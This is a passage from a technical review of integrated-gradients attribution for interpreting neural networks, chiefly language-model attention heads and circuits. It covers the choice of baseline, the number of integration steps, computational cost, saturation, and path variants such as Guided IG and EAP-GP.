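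Their remedy is to change the model. Their classifier uses events recorded by smart glasses, such as blinks and head movements, to detect when the wearer switches tasks. They gave it a single attention head and removed the connection that bypasses it. With all attention weights at zero, the rest of the classifier receives the same empty input whatever the glasses recorded, so F(0) is a constant, 0.424 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, a long period when the wearer's head was still had a score of −0.423, which accounts for the whole fall from 0.424 to an output of 0.001.

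Ouyang and colleagues consider 0.424 reasonably neutral because it is near the middle of the scale. That is debatable, since only 34 percent of their examples contained a switch. They also found that the scores were consistent across 165 trained versions of the model, with a reliability of 0.744 for one version and 0.998 for the average of all 165. The second figure follows almost automatically from the first: 165 × 0.744 / (1 + 164 × 0.744) = 0.998.

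Retraining the classifier on selected types of event gives better evidence. It reached an AUC of 0.906 with the three highest-scoring types but only 0.776 with the seven lowest-scoring types, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores therefore identify useful events. Ouyang and colleagues didn't compare them with scores from an unmodified model, so it's unknown whether the redesign made them more accurate. The redesign also can't be used to study an existing language model, which has many heads and depends on its residual stream.

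The zero baseline is defensible even if F(0) is not neutral. The scores still sum to F(A) − F(0), and they describe what one layer's attention adds, given the rest of the model. Someone deciding which heads to prune needs this comparison, because a pruned head outputs zero while the rest of the model keeps running. The scores mislead only readers who treat them as shares of the entire prediction.

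Rows that sum to less than 1 are also normal in some models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each attention head in these open-weight models has a learned bias in the denominator of its softmax, which allows it to pay no attention to any token. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the bias acts as the score of an extra, imaginary token. The model discards that token's weight and doesn't rescale the others. If the bias is b, the weight on a real token is

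wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …).

With b = 0, two real tokens that both score −5 each get a weight of about 0.007. Lowering every real token's score by the same amount shrinks their weights in proportion, as happens along the path to the zero baseline. Such a head could therefore produce every set of weights on that path except exact zero. An ordinary head can't shrink all its weights together, but it can have nearly the same effect on later layers by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero.

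### Starting from uniform attention

Uniform attention is always a possible softmax output, and it needs no second prompt. Franco and colleagues produce it by setting every attention score to zero. The head then favours no token but still passes on the average of the value vectors, so this baseline removes only the head's selectivity.

If the path also moves the value vectors, a baseline with uniform attention must specify those vectors too. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) uses IG to measure how much each token entering a BERT layer contributes to each token leaving it. It compares two baselines for the attention heads. One replaces every incoming vector with zero, and the other replaces them all with copies of the vector at the position under study. Both make all the keys identical, so attention is uniform. With zero vectors the head outputs only a constant, while with copies it outputs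 what that position would receive if it attended only to itself. The second baseline therefore isolates what the other tokens add.

Suzuki and colleagues scored the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer separately, combined the scores, and checked how closely the result matched IG scores for the whole layer. When they scored the whole layer from the copied-vector baseline, using that baseline for attention as well gave the closest match, with an average distance of 0.214. The feed-forward baseline hardly mattered, since switching between the two best options changed the distance by about 0.001. This comparison tests whether two sets of IG scores agree, not whether either set predicts the effect of an intervention.

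Another problem with the copied-vector baseline is that the position under study always scores zero, because it has the same vector at both ends of the path. Suzuki and colleagues had to estimate its contribution in another way. Every fixed baseline has this problem, because IG multiplies each average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero wherever the input matches the baseline. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) gives the example of an image classifier with a black image as the baseline, where black pixels can never receive credit, even if the object in the picture is black.

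### Corrupted prompts and the middle of the path

When the baseline comes from a corrupted prompt, anything that is the same in both runs gets a score of zero. This is useful because it excludes general machinery, such as the parts that handle grammar. *MIB* points out that the choice of corrupted prompt largely defines the task. For example, if the corrupted prompt for indirect object identification contains a random name, the task becomes choosing the correct name over a random one, rather than simply producing the correct name.

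*MIB* also notes that counterfactual values have the advantage of being ones the model actually produces. The blends along the path may not share this advantage. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) offers some theoretical support for choosing a close match. It shows that, under mild assumptions, a baseline nearer to the ideal counterfactual has a tighter upper bound on how far its IG scores can be from the ideal ones. This is only a bound, so the nearer baseline could still have a larger actual error.

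A head can be saturated on both the clean and the corrupted prompt. In the swapped-weights example, it puts 0.99 of its attention on one token in the clean run and 0.99 on the other in the corrupted run. The gap between the two attention scores is log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 in the clean run and −4.6 in the corrupted run. If the scores move in a straight line, the gap reaches zero halfway along the path, where the sigmoid is steepest, so most of the change in the attention weights happens near the middle.

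The halfway point of the path is the uniform baseline, so the second half is the same as the path from uniform attention and changes the output by 0.098. The first half, which undoes the preference for the other token, adds another 0.098, giving the total of 0.196 in the table. If the corrupted run is less saturated than the clean one, the steep part lies closer to the corrupted end. For example, a gap that goes from −2 to 8 crosses zero a fifth of the way along. With a uniform baseline, the steep part is at the start. In EAP-IG, the attention scores needn't move in a straight line, so the gap can cross zero at any point.

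The two baselines also differ in how much credit they give for suppressing other tokens. Suppose the scores for three tokens are (8, 0, 0) in the clean run and (0, 8, 0) in the corrupted run. Halfway between them the scores are (4, 4, 0), and the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. The third token never has more weight than this, so contributions that suppress it get very little credit. On a path from uniform attention, it starts with a third of the weight, which is why IG overrated the suppression of weakly competing tokens in the earlier three-token example. The corrupted prompt is therefore better for explaining why a head attends to one particular token rather than another, and uniform attention is better for explaining why it attends to that token rather than all the rest.

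### Averages, absent features and neutral tokens

When matched prompts are hard to construct, as with natural text, the average activation over a dataset is an easy substitute, but it may not resemble the activation on any actual prompt. Suppose the gap between two attention scores is 8 on three quarters of prompts and −8 on the rest. The mean gap is 4, where the head is still saturated. Moving from 4 to 8 raises the first token's weight by only 0.018. If we instead compare a prompt that has a gap of 8 with each prompt in the dataset, the difference in weight is 0 for three quarters of them and 0.9993 for the others, which averages 0.25. The mean baseline understates this average difference by a factor of 14.

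*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* uses expected gradients, which averages IG scores over many baselines drawn from a dataset. Each baseline is a real example, and no single input value automatically gets a score of zero, as it would with one fixed baseline.

Zero is a natural baseline for a sparse autoencoder feature because most features are off on any given token. Hanna and Mueller used it for their garden-path sentences. Setting one feature to zero usually gives a plausible activation, but setting every feature at a location to zero leaves only the autoencoder's constant and its reconstruction error, which is unlikely to match the activation on any prompt.

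Zero is harder to justify for the embedding of an input word. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that an all-zero input isn't valid text, but argued that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. This seems to hold less well for large language models. In *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), IG from zero embeddings gave far too much credit to words early in the prompt and obscured the decisive word, "Columbia". The points near zero were unlike anything the model had processed in training, and their gradients were so large that they dominated the average. Normalization probably contributes to these large gradients. Many language models rescale each vector to a standard length before using it, so a change of a given size affects a short vector more than a long one.

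For models such as BERT, the mask token is a better option because they learn to predict the words it hides. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) recommends it over the padding token that fills out short inputs, arguing that the padding token's embedding is untrained and could lie close to some words and far from others. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also prefers the mask token, but suggests the opposite reason, that training may have altered the padding embedding. Its measurements are more informative than either explanation. For inputs of 25 to 100 tokens, the model's output was between 0.05 and 0.08 when every token was a mask, and between 0.69 and 1.12 when every token was padding. With a single token, the outputs were almost the same, at 1.36 and 1.40.

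A baseline with an output near zero is convenient because the attributions then sum to roughly the model's output for the input, which is why *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) treats a near-zero output as the criterion for a good baseline. However, this criterion isn't sufficient. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a carefully altered picture of a microscope could score zero for "elephant", and attributions computed with it as the baseline could reflect the alteration.

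A mask token works best as a baseline when the model has learned what it means. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses one for a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked positions, so a mask represents missing information. Autoregressive models such as GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma predict one token after another and have no equivalent. For them, a corrupted prompt is usually a safer choice than an invented neutral token.

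### Matching the baseline to the ablation

To test a circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with zeros, averages or values from a corrupted run. The scores used to choose the circuit should predict the effect of that same replacement. Setting the weights of the head in the first example to zero lowers the output by 0.998, while giving it the corrupted run's weights lowers the output by 0.196. Suppose a second head adds 0.5 in the clean run and nothing in the corrupted run, so that either replacement lowers the output by 0.5. The first head then ranks above the second with a zero baseline but below it with a corrupted one. If a researcher selects heads with one baseline and tests them with the other, the circuit may perform poorly even though every score is exact.

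*FlyHack* (2026) measured this problem in a vision model whose connections follow a connectome, a map of the wiring in a brain. It treats replacement with zero, with an average and with a counterfactual value as different causal questions. When the test replaced connections with averages, EAP scores computed for that replacement had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the true effects, compared with 0.126 for scores computed for replacement with zero. Among the connections that mattered most, the correlations were 0.783 and 0.132. Both sets of scores used a single gradient, so the reference value alone explains the difference. In language models, *MIB* likewise found that when the test used counterfactual values, circuits chosen with those values did better than circuits chosen with averages.

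Published work doesn't always follow this rule. Marks and colleagues scored features against a corrupted prompt but tested their circuits by replacing features with their average values. A feature whose average is close to its value in the clean run can have a high score and still make little difference in that test. Kharlapenko and colleagues used zero for both, so their single-gradient scores at least estimated the effect of the same replacement they tested.

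## Choosing the number of steps and counting the cost

In practice, IG averages the gradient over a finite number of points, so the scores depend on the step count m and where the points lie, as well as on the baseline. More points give a better approximation but require more passes through the model.

### Three ways to add up the gradients

Divide the path into m equal steps. To estimate how much the output changes over one step, multiply the length of the step by a gradient. The common rules differ in which gradient they use:

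- A right-hand sum uses the gradient at the end of each step. EAP-IG and self-attention attribution use this rule. Marks and colleagues use its mirror image, a left-hand sum.
- A midpoint sum uses the gradient halfway through each step.
- A trapezoidal sum averages the gradients at the two ends of each step. Neighbouring steps share an end, so this takes m + 1 gradients. ACC++ uses this rule.

In the earlier example of the saturated head, the gap s between the two attention scores goes from 0 to 8. With m = 5, each step is 1.6 long, so the right-hand points are 1.6, 3.2, 4.8, 6.4 and 8. The sigmoid's slopes at these points are 0.1398, 0.0376, 0.0081, 0.0017 and 0.0003. Their sum is 0.1875, and multiplying it by the step length gives 0.300. The true change in the attention weight is 0.4997, so the right-hand sum is 40 percent too low. The same calculation at the midpoints, 0.8, 2.4, 4, 5.6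 and 7.2, gives 0.4996.

The right-hand sum is inaccurate because it skips the start of the path, where the sigmoid is steepest. Its error is close to half a step times the difference between the slopes at the two ends, or 0.8 × 0.2497 = 0.1997. This error only halves when m doubles, so the right-hand sum needs 40 steps to get within 5 percent of the true value, while the midpoint sum needs three. Switching to the midpoint sum takes no extra passes, so there is little reason to prefer a right-hand sum on a path like this one.

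The example flatters the midpoint and trapezoidal sums, though, because the path starts exactly at the centre of the sigmoid, where the slope is momentarily constant. Other paths are less kind, as these results for m = 5 show:

| Path of s | True change | Right-hand | Midpoint | Trapezoidal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 0.4997 | 0.300 | 0.4996 | 0.4997 |
| −2 to 8 | 0.880 | 0.751 | 0.892 | 0.856 |
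| −20 to 20 | 1.000 | 0.283 | 2.005 | 0.283 |

### When the points miss the steep region

In the last row, every rule fails. The slope exceeds half its peak only between about −1.8 and 1.8, which is less than a tenth of the path. With m = 5, the right-hand points are −12, −4, 4, 12 and 20, and none falls in that region. With m = 4, the points are −10, 0, 10 and 20. The point at 0 is exactly at the peak, and the sum applies that slope to a stretch 10 units long. The result is 2.50, although an attention weight can't change by more than 1.

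So a small m can make a score far too high or far too low, and adding a single step can turn one error into the other. The midpoint sum has the same problem at different step counts:

| m | Right-hand | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.50 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 2.01 |
| 8 | 1.32 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both rules are accurate to about 1 percent once each step changes the gap by 2.5 or less. The number of steps a head needs therefore grows with how far its attention scores move. A head that switches from one strongly favoured token to another needs more steps than a head that starts from uniform attention.

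Even the poor estimates are much better than a single gradient. At s = 20 the slope is about two billionths, so attribution patching would estimate a change of 0.00000008. An estimate of 0.28 is wrong by a factor of about four, but it could still rank the component near the top.

### Step counts in use

Published step counts range from 5 to 1,000, and the evidence for them varies just as much:

| What the method scores | m | Published support for the choice |
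|---|---|---|
| Edges, with EAP-IG | 5 | A comparison of circuits on three tasks |
| Sparse features | 10 | A comparison with one gradient, not with other step counts |
| Neurons | 10 | None specific to the step count |
| Attention weights, with self-attention attribution | 20 | A statement that 20 works well in practice |
| Contributions to one softmax, with ACC++ | 64 | None, but the accuracy is easy to calculate |
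| Input words or pixels | 20 to 1,000 | Checks of the total against the change in output |

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG with nine step counts from 2 to 50 on indirect object identification, greater-than and gender bias in GPT-2 Small. Two steps produced an unfaithful circuit for greater-than. Every larger number gave about the same faithfulness, so they concluded that three would probably be enough and chose five to be safe. But they did not test capital–country, subject–verb agreement or hypernymy, the three tasks on which EAP-IG improved most over EAP. Integration had hardly helped on two of the tasks they did test, so the results on those two are weak evidence of how many steps it needs.

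Hanna and colleagues suggest two reasons why so few steps are enough. One is that finding a good circuit doesn't require an accurate integral, which fits the sigmoid example, where a rough sum already corrects most of the error. The other is that a clean and a corrupted prompt are much closer together than a photograph and the black image often used as its baseline. The second reason is less convincing for saturated attention. Changing one name in a prompt may change the embeddings only slightly, but it can shift a head's attention from one token to another, and the attention scores may change a lot as it does.

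Averaging over prompts probably helps too. The steep region lies at a different point on the path for each prompt, so some sums are too high and others too low, and the errors partly cancel. In the example with m = 4, averaging the sum over all possible positions of the steep region between two points would give almost exactly 1. Scoring edges on a single prompt lacks this benefit and so needs more steps.

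In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used ten steps to score neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, building on the code of Marks and colleagues. They say IG is noisy in deep models and takes a lot of compute to calculate accurately, and they prefer a method that needs one backward pass.

The 64 steps in ACC++ are easier to defend. Franco and colleagues integrate through one softmax, and a single forward pass supplies all the numbers they need, so extra steps take almost no computation. In the two-token case, for a path that starts from equal scores, the error of a 64-step trapezoidal sum reaches 1 percent only when the path ends at a score gap of about 160.

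Researchers who attribute an output to input words usually take many more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to bring the sum of the attributions within 5 percent of the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model, which they described as highly nonlinear. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps. The error levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, and at 1,000 for a Qwen model.

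### Why no fixed number suits every prompt

Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed study of step counts in language models, *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*. They attributed the predictions of BERT and RoBERTa text classifiers to input words, using two sizes of each model, three datasets and 100 texts per combination. They measured error as the gap between the sum of the scores and the true difference in output, divided by that difference.

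The number of steps needed varied widely between texts. For the larger BERT model on news articles, more than 60 of the 100 texts came within 5 percent using at most 100 steps, and 98 did so within 1,000. In each of the twelve combinations, 95 to 100 texts came within 5 percent by 1,000 steps. A few texts still had errors above 100 percent with more than 1,000 steps, and some errors exceeded 700 percent even with 5,000.

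These figures are somewhat generous, because they record the first step count at which a text came within 5 percent. The error doesn't fall steadily as m grows, so a sum can reach the right value by chance and then move away. In one case the error was largest with 270 steps and smallest with 870. Makino and colleagues plotted the gradients along that path and found a large spike that fell between the points of the coarser grid, much as the sigmoid's steep region does when m = 5.

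A single saturated head can't account for the worst cases. In the two-token example, a sum with 5,000 steps could be 700 percent too high only if the gap between the attention scores changed by about 160,000 along the path. These cases may instead arise because many layers compound one another's sensitivity.

Makino and colleagues also tried Gauss–Legendre integration, which uses unevenly spaced points with different weights. It is extremely accurate for smooth functions, but it consistently did worse than the simple sum here. Choosing the sample points by optimization is more promising. Singhi and Swain (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, report that this cuts the computation by up to a factor of four.

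### A procedure for stopping

Since the right number of steps isn't known in advance, the practical solution is to keep increasing m until the results stop changing:

1. Run the model at both ends of the path and record the true difference in the output.
2. Compute the scores with a modest m, such as 10, and compare their sum with the true difference. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check, and 5 percent is the usual tolerance.
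3. Double m and repeat, as Makino and colleagues suggest, until the sum is within the tolerance at two successive step counts. Requiring two guards against an accidental match.
4. Compare the top-ranked items at those two step counts. Stop if they are largely the same items with the same signs. Otherwise, keep doubling.

If the true difference is close to zero, a percentage is meaningless, so a fixed tolerance that is small compared with the largest scores works better.

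When you double the number of steps in a right-hand or trapezoidal sum, you can reuse every gradient already computed, because the finer grid contains every point of the coarser one. Going from 10 to 20, 40 and then 80 steps therefore takes no more gradients than starting with 80. Midpoint sums can't reuse their points, so the same sequence takes 10 + 20 + 40 + 80 = 150 gradients. The trapezoidal sum is a good default because it is about as accurate as the midpoint sum and can reuse earlier gradients.

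The second step requires knowing which scores should add up to what:

| Method | Scores to add | What the sum should equal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention attribution | All attention weights in one layer | Output with those weights minus output with all of them at zero |
| Sparse features, scored one location at a time | All features and the error node at one location | Effect of patching the whole location |
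| ACC++ | All candidates on the query side, or all on the key side | The attention weight minus 1/n |
| EAP-IG | Only the edges that leave the embedding layer | Metric on the clean prompt minus metric on the corrupted one |

For EAP-IG, the total doesn't test the scores of edges deeper in the model, so only comparing rankings can show whether there are too few steps for those edges. A stable ranking can still be wrong, because adding steps doesn't remove the error that comes from using the sender's total change.

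### A correct total with wrong parts

The sum of the scores can be right even when the individual scores are badly wrong. Suppose that one head supports the answer and another opposes it, as some heads do in indirect object identification. The output is the first head's attention weight on a certain token, minus the second head's weight on its own token, plus a third component's contribution, which rises from 0 to 0.5 in a straight line. In both heads, the gap between the attention scores goes from −20 to 20. Right-hand sums give:

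| m | Supporting head | Opposing head | Third component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.50 | −2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.28 | −0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.14 | −1.14 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The total equals the true difference of 0.50 at every step count, because the errors in the two heads cancel. But with m = 5, the third component ranks first when it should rank last. Doubling m to 10 reveals the error, because both heads then rank above the third component. The procedure therefore compares rankings as well as totals.

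Real heads won't cancel this neatly, but there is evidence that large contributions of opposite sign are common along IG paths. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) describes an image classifier whose output hardly changed over the last 70 percent of the path from a black image to the photograph, even though the pixel gradients remained large. The pixels' contributions must have nearly cancelled at each point, so a mistake in how the sum divided them among the pixels would barely change the total.

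Errors can also be concentrated in a few items. When Makino and colleagues examined texts whose totals were wrong, most words had roughly the right scores, but a few were far off. They suspect that the contributions of those few words swing between positive and negative along the path and should sum to zero, but that a grid that samples only some of the swings gives them nonzero scores. A 5 percent error in the total may therefore mean a large error in one important item.

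### Counting passes

Each point on the path takes one forward and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so together they are equivalent to about three forward passes. The total depends mainly on how many separate paths the method needs:

- EAP-IG uses one path through the input and scores every edge from the same m gradients, however deep the model is.
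- Self-attention attribution and the feature method of Marks and colleagues use a separate path for each layer or location, so the number of gradients is m times the number of locations.
- Head-by-head IG gives every component its own path, so the number of gradients is m times the number of components.

Compare GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 156 heads and feed-forward blocks, with a model of 32 layers, each containing 32 heads and a feed-forward block. These are the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,056 such components. If every head has separate query, key and value inputs, the larger model has 1,592,881 edges. (Llama shares keys and values between heads, so its real number is lower.) With m = 10, one prompt takes the following amounts of computation, in units of one forward pass:

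| Method | GPT-2 Small | 32-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| One path through the input | 30 | 30 |
| One path per layer | 360 | 960 |
| One path per component | 4,680 | 31,680 |
| Exact patching of every component | 156 | 1,056 |
| Exact patching of every edge | 32,491 | 1,592,881 |

The table leaves out the few extra forward passes that record the activations at each end, and it counts every pass as a run of the whole model. In practice, changing an activation in a late layer requires recomputing only the layers after it, which saves roughly half the work for both per-layer paths and exact patching.

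Using one path per component can at best reproduce the results of exact patching, and here it takes 30 times as much computation. In GPT-2 Small, using one path per layer to score whole heads and blocks takes more than twice as much computation as patching each component exactly, and in the 32-layer model it takes about as much.

Per-layer paths become worthwhile when each location has thousands of parts. The 19 autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M have 622,592 features in total at every token position. Ten-step IG across all 19 takes 190 forward and backward passes, equivalent to 570 forward passes. Most features are off on any given token and need no patching, but even if only 1 percent were active, patching them one at a time would take more than 6,000 forward passes per position.

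Running time needn't grow in proportion to these counts. The points on one path don't depend on one another, so a GPU with enough memory can process several at once. Hao and colleagues report that self-attention attribution takes about one second for a 128-token text in BERT on an Nvidia V100 GPU.

The extra computation for per-layer paths doesn't reliably produce better edge circuits. *MIB* compared the two forms of EAP-IG, with five steps each, by the average distance of their circuits' faithfulness from 1 across a range of circuit sizes. The form with one path through the input generally did best. The per-layer form was slightly better on indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5 0.5B (0.01 against 0.02), but clearly worse on easy science questions in Llama 3.1 8B (0.30 against 0.11).

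Exact edge patching was feasible only for the two smallest models in the benchmark. It did slightly better than EAP-IG on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, but in Qwen its distance was 0.49, not far below the 0.72 of randomly chosen circuits. *MIB* suggests that the Qwen result may be poor because exact patching was so slow that it had to use fewer prompts. If so, averaging rough scores over many prompts can be a better use of the same computation than calculating exact scores on a few.

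Computing the scores may not be the slowest part of the work. When Hanna and colleagues moved to GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, measuring the faithfulness of the finished circuits took longer than running EAP-IG. In a study like that, doubling m from 5 to 10 would less than double the total time, and it would show whether the top-ranked edges change with more steps.

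## Saturation that remains along the path

Taking more steps brings the sum closer to the exact integral but doesn't remove saturation along the path. The output may hardly change along most of the path, so many of the gradients come from these flat stretches. And if two tokens carry the same information, changing one attention score may not change the output anywhere on the path, in which case integrated gradients assigns that score zero attribution.

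### Flat stretches in image classifiers

The most detailed measurements of flat stretches come from image classifiers. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, split each IG path at the point where the output had made 90 percent of its total change. They computed scores for the part before the split and the part after it, which add up to ordinary IG. They did this for 2,500 photographs and three classifiers, with a baseline of zero and 200 steps:

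| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the split along the path | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Total absolute size of the late scores, relative to the early ones | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Similarity of early scores to ordinary IG (1 = same direction) | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Similarity of late scores to ordinary IG | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

By completeness, the late scores sum to only a tenth of the change in output. But their absolute values are much larger than those of the early scores, so the positive and negative late contributions must mostly cancel. In Inception-v3, the late-to-early ratio was still 1.6 with the split at 99 percent of the change.

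Miglani and colleagues tested which part of the path ranked pixels better by removing pixels from highest score to lowest and from lowest to highest, then measuring the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a more informative ranking. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 with the early scores, 0.249 with ordinary IG and 0.157 with the late scores. The order was the same for the other two classifiers. The early scores also changed less when the team added slight noise to the image. Most of the ordinary IG attribution for these classifiers therefore comes from the less informative part of the path, though dropping that part improves the ranking only modestly.

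### Zero gradients and gradients that cancel

The output changes along a straight path at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ. This sum can be zero because every term is zero, which doesn't distort the scores, or because large terms cancel, which does.

A gradient of exactly zero adds nothing to the integral. If the gap between two attention scores goes from −8 to 8, the middle 60 percent of the path accounts for 98 percent of the change in the attention weight. The gradients in the outer 40 percent are close to zero, and they belong in the average because the weight barely changes there. If we averaged only the middle gradients but still multiplied by the full distance of 16, the score would be 1.64, although the weight changes by only 0.9993. Saturated stretches do use up steps, which is a disadvantage when m is small.

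Cancelling terms, by contrast, each leave a score. *Guided Integrated Gradients* found that irrelevant pixels could accumulate credit along parts of the path where the output was flat but the pixel gradients stayed large. The gradients at successive points also tended to be similar, so averaging them didn't remove the unwanted part.

But some terms that cancel are real effects, not noise. Suppose that input a raises the output from 0 to 1 over the first third of the path. Over the whole path, input b steadily adds a total of 1 and input c steadily subtracts 1. The output is flat for the last two thirds, yet removing b or c alone would change it by 1. If we cut the path where the output levels off, b and c get scores of 0.33 and −0.33 instead of 1 and −1. The pixel-removal tests suggest that cutting the path discards more noise than signal in image classifiers. In a language model where some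 attention heads make the right answer less likely, cutting the path could discard real effects.

A saturated softmax is mostly an example of the harmless case, because the gradients for its queries and keys approach zero. The final softmax can even reduce noise. Miglani and colleagues point out that using a probability p as the output multiplies the gradient of its logit by p(1 − p). When p is close to 1, this suppresses the large cancelling gradients that would remain if the output were the logit.

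### Weighting the gradients

*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) keeps the whole path but multiplies each gradient by the rate at which the output changes at that point. Gradients from stretches where the output is flat then contribute little, whether or not they cancel.

They also space the points unevenly. The algorithm first measures the output at equally spaced points, then computes more gradients where the output changed most. In one example, 31 of 50 gradients fell in the first fifth of the path. With this spacing, 50 steps gave about the same attributions as 600 equal steps.

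They tested the method on 5,000 photographs. In the insertion test, one adds pixels to a blurred image from the highest score down, and the score is higher if the classifier soon recognizes the object. In the deletion test, one removes them in the same order, and a lower score is better. With ResNet-101, the results were:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IG | 0.498 | 0.181 |
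| IG cut off at 90 percent of the change | 0.535 | 0.148 |
| Guided IG | 0.547 | 0.155 |
| Integrated decision gradients | 0.592 | 0.108 |

A separate comparison shows that the weighting matters more than the spacing. Uneven spacing alone raised ordinary IG's insertion score from 0.513 to 0.532, while weighting alone raised it to 0.546. Together they raised it to 0.586. The larger gain from weighting makes sense if the main problem is cancelling gradients, since better spacing only estimates the same integral more efficiently.

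However, the weighting changes what the scores add up to. Walker and colleagues say that their method keeps IG's axioms, including completeness, when the output never falls along the path. The softmax is a counterexample. If g(t) is the output at position t, the weighted scores sum to ∫₀¹ g′(t)² dt, which generally differs from g(1) − g(0). For a head whose gap goes from −20 to 20, the sum is 6.67, although the attention weight changes by only 1. For a head whose gap goes from −2.5 to 2.5, the sum is 0.81 and the weight changes by 0.85. The first head's total is therefore about eight times the second's, although its weight changes by less than a fifth more. Pixel rankings within one image may be unaffected, but the scores are a poor way to compare attention heads.

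### Bending the path

Guided IG takes a path around the difficult regions. At each step, it moves only the features with the smallest absolute gradients among those that have not yet reached their final values. The implementation moves 10 percent of the features at a time. The path still ends at the actual input, so completeness holds. But each step depends on the gradients from the one before, so a GPU can't process the points for one input in parallel.

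The results depended on how far the path could stray from the straight line. For photographs classified by an Inception model, agreement with human annotations of the object rose from 0.655 with ordinary IG to 0.712, where 0.5 is chance. For a classifier of retinal scans, agreement fell from 0.833 to 0.619, but forcing the path to rejoin the straight line at 20 points raised it to 0.863.

A bent path can also divide credit very unequally. In the earlier example, the query went from 0 to 2 and the key from 0 to 4, and ordinary IG gave each 0.2498. With small steps, Guided IG moves the key first because the key has the smaller gradient near the start. The key reaches 4 while the query is still almost 0, so the attention score stays near 0 and the key gets almost no credit. The query then moves to 2 and gets nearly all of the 0.4997. The total is correct, but a researcher would conclude that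 the key hardly matters, even though patching it alone has the full effect.

Zhuo and Ge build a path in the opposite direction, starting from the input. They choose a reference example from another class, and each step changes the input in the direction that most quickly brings the model's internal representation closer to that of the reference. The resulting path, which they call GradPath, usually doesn't reach the reference, so they use its endpoint as the baseline. They multiply each gradient by the corresponding step along the path, which preserves completeness relative to that endpoint.

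The toy example for GradPath is the function max(x₁, x₂ − 1), with an input of (3, 3) and a reference of (0, 0). On the straight line between them, x₁ is always larger than x₂ − 1, so x₂ gets no credit. GradPath follows a path that ends at (0, 1) and gives x₂ some credit. On ImageNet photographs, the method raised the insertion score from 0.476 to 0.656. On the only text dataset, where a classifier sorts questions by type, the score rose only from 0.937 to 0.942.

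### EAP-GP

*EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of path to circuit discovery. The paper found that, for an edge in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the gradient stayed near zero for the first and last fifths of EAP-IG's straight path. With m = 5, EAP-IG takes gradients at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so only the points at 0.4 and 0.6 are clearly outside these stretches.

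The path from −8 to 8 shows that a head saturated in both runs would produce this pattern, but Zhang and colleagues did not trace the flatness to attention. The main problem is that only two points are left to measure everything outside the flat stretches, although they argue that the flat stretches themselves make the scores unreliable.

EAP-GP starts at the clean input, γ₀, and moves it in steps. Let G(γ) be the model's output at a point γ on the path. Each step reduces the squared distance between this output and the output of the corrupted run:

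g = gradient of ‖G(γₖ) − G(corrupted)‖² with respect to γₖ

γₖ₊₁ = γₖ − g / ‖g‖

Dividing g by its own length makes every step exactly one unit long. The score of an edge then has the same form as in EAP-IG, with the new points in place of the blends:

EAP-GP(u → v) = (z_u,clean − z_u,corr) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM(γₖ), with k running from 1 to m.

Zhang and colleagues write the path in terms of one edge's activation. *CircuitKIT* implements it as a path for the token embeddings, which all the edges can share. When two prompts differ in one name, EAP-IG's blends change only the embedding at that position. EAP-GP can also change the embeddings of words that are the same in both prompts, because g is generally nonzero at those positions too.

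### Results on six tasks

Zhang and colleagues used the same six tasks as Hanna and colleagues, with m = 5. When circuits in GPT-2 Small kept 2.5 percent of the edges (97.5 percent sparsity), faithfulness in percent was:

| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 56.9 | 62.4 | 80.1 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 75.9 | 84.6 | 96.1 |
| Hypernymy | 45.6 | 55.6 | 67.2 |
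| Capital–country | 60.5 | 91.6 | 93.7 |
| Gender bias | 90.1 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Greater-than | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

The headline gain of 17.7 points on indirect object identification depends on the size of the circuit. At three of the seven sizes tested, EAP-GP and EAP-IG were within 1.5 points of each other. EAP-IG's faithfulness also fell by almost 4 points between the two largest sizes, which widened the gap. The improvement on hypernymy is more convincing because EAP-GP led at every size. It also led at every size on subject–verb agreement, by as much as 23 points.

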